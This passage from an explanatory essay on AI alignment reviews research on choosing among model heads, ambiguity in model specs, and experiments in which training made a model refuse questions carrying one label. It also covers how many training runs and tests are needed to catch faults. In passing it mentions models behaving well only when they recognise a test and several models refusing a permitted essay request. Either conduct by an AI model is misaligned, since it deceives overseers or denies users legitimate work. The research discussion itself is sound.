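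These figures assume that somebody always picks the best model. Teney and colleagues also used the method on tumour images, where accuracy at the familiar hospitals did not predict which model would do best at a new one. They found that labels for 1% of the new hospital's images would be enough to choose between the models.

Choosing between heads would be much harder for values. Anyone can recognise a cow on sand, but if two assistants disagree about whether to report a user's crime to the police, the developers may disagree too. DivDis also needs examples of the situations where the model will work. A hospital can supply unlabelled scans, but nobody may have foreseen the situation that exposes a bad value. Developers can also tell from one photograph whether a head goes by animal or background, because there are only two candidates, but an assistant might make the right choice in a dilemma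 for any of several reasons, including that it recognises a test.

The nearest experiment on human preferences shows how the choice depends on who makes it. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, gave a reward model 100 heads, trained them all on the same comparisons, and then weighted each head by how well it fitted a few new examples. If head $k$ makes $L_k$ mistakes on those examples, its weight is

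$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}.$$

A head that makes two more mistakes than another gets about a seventh of the other's weight. The table shows accuracy on two sets of human judgements, one about which answer is more helpful and one about which is less harmful.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 heads weighted equally | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Reweighted with examples about helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
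| Reweighted with examples about harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

The heads had learned somewhat different preferences from the same data, and a few examples could bring out one or another. But the examples only reflect what someone wants, and people who care most about helpfulness would choose different heads from people who care most about avoiding harm. The reweighted models were also well short of the fine-tuned ones on harmlessness. Reweighting cannot recover a preference that no combination of heads captures, so it cannot remove a bad value that every head shares.

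### Stating the intended values more clearly

Developers could make the choice easier by specifying in advance what they want. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how far existing specs do this. They randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, then used language models to write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones, a conflict between social equity and business success. Claude Opus 4's response favored the lower price, while GPT-4.1's emphasized profitability.

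Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. A Claude model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and there was strong disagreement across most models in over 70,000.

Models from rival companies have different specs, so they may disagree because their developers want different things. Comparing five OpenAI models is more informative because they all share OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three language models judged whether the five models' answers complied with it. In the table, a model fails if most of the judges found its answer non-compliant or could not tell.

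| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed to comply with the spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If the spec were clear, one would expect the opposite, since five very different answers should include at least one that complies. In some of these cases, the spec contradicts itself. It tells models to assume that users mean well and also to withhold dangerous information, so when a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal, any answer breaks one of the rules.

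Other cases were ambiguous. One parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied a detailed one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it a violation of the factual accuracy rule because it left out established theories. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Developers use similar judgements to train models, so a disputed rule can give a model conflicting training signals.

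The study does not show that gaps in the spec caused the models to differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data and other parts of training probably contributed. The five OpenAI models also differ in size and design, so their disagreements don't show how changing only the random seed would affect a model's behavior. Looking for disagreements also misses departures from the spec that all the models share. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec tells models to present any point of view when asked.

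Clearer wording does help judges agree. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) applied two practices from law to a panel of language models acting as judges. They rewrote rules that the models interpreted differently, as a regulator might clarify a vague statute, and they told the models which principles of interpretation to follow. Both changes made the judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations.

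Consistent judgements can still be wrong, and no rule anticipates every case. He et al. put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in. A better spec also has to affect what the model learns, which is the purpose of midtraining. A spec can at least settle which of two values the developers want. Without that, they have no target for broader training or for choosing among several models.

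### When training selects a policy that fails elsewhere

All these remedies assume that good behaviour in training will spread to similar situations. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which it does the reverse. They treat a language model as a mixture of policies,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x),$$

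so that it answers a prompt $x$ according to policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$. In their idealised account, reinforcement learning leaves the policies alone and changes only the weights. Each weight depends on an adjustable number $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, training changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

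$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn more than the average gain weight, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in the long run all the weight goes to those with the highest reward. They also prove that training amplifies initial differences among these. For two policies $i$ and $j$ that both earn the maximum $r^*$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r),$$

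which is positive if $w_i$ is larger than $w_j$ and some weight remains on worse policies. Suppose two policies earn full reward and start with weights of 50% and 30%, while a third earns nothing and starts with 20%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the other two have reached about 78% and 21%.

Training can turn one policy's modest lead over another into a large one even when the reward does not favor either. Separate runs could end up with different policies if the lead came from the random seed, but they would all tend to end up with the same one if it came from a pretrained model they all start from.

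In their main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy science questions and fine-tuned a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on a mixture of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The model learned to play each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

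| Questions | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 40% | 63% |
| Labelled B | 40% | 0% |

The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training had made it play Alice every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The same thing happened in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different collections of questions.

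Broader training did not solve the problem in a larger version with six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered questions with three of the labels. After training on A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of those questions correctly and none of the others. In another version, the labels were years and each character stopped answering after a certain date. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 corrected the model's answers for each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero, so a developer who kept retraining on the latest data would always be one year behind.

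The researchers planted this behaviour. No character in the mixture answered questions with all six labels, or questions from 2027, so training could not select one that did. In the idealised account, a character who answered all six labels would have tied with the one who answered only A, D and F, and their starting weights would have decided between them. Training on a fourth label would have broken the tie in favour of the character who answered all six. The experiments therefore show that success in training can make behaviour elsewhere worse, but not how often this happens. The frequency depends on whether ordinary pretraining gives much weight to policies that behave well only in recognisable training situations. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as existence proofs and do not expect natural failures to look much like them.

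### How many runs and which tests

If wider training cannot guarantee good values, developers might hope to catch bad ones by testing. When a fraction $p$ of training runs go wrong, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and reaching a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ runs.

| Share of runs that go wrong | Chance of seeing one in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
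|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 87% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | About 1,500 |

If 100 runs all looked fine, a developer could rule out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that the tests would detect a bad run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried 11 pairs of objects, and the one maze agent in 512 that strongly preferred the white gem stood out with just one pair.

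If one training run in 500 produces a fault, a company that releases a single model has only a 0.2% chance of releasing one with that fault. Testing that model thoroughly is a better use of money than training 1,500 others. The risk grows with the number of separately trained models in use. Among 1,000 of them, about two would have the fault.

The same formula applies to the number of test conversations. A model that misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000 would probably do so at least once in 30,000 test conversations, which take far less compute than 30,000 training runs. But this works only if the test conversations resemble those in real use. The model that always played Alice would pass every test labelled A, so those tests would not show that it fails when the label is B.

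When every run shares an error, testing one model is enough to find it, but only if the test includes a situation where the error appears. The models that Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned on sound advice, such as choosing breeding animals by sex, gave misaligned answers to at least 29% of questions about treating men and women equally. At that rate, ten such questions would have exposed the error about 97% of the time, but testers would have needed to think of asking a model trained on farming advice about hiring staff.
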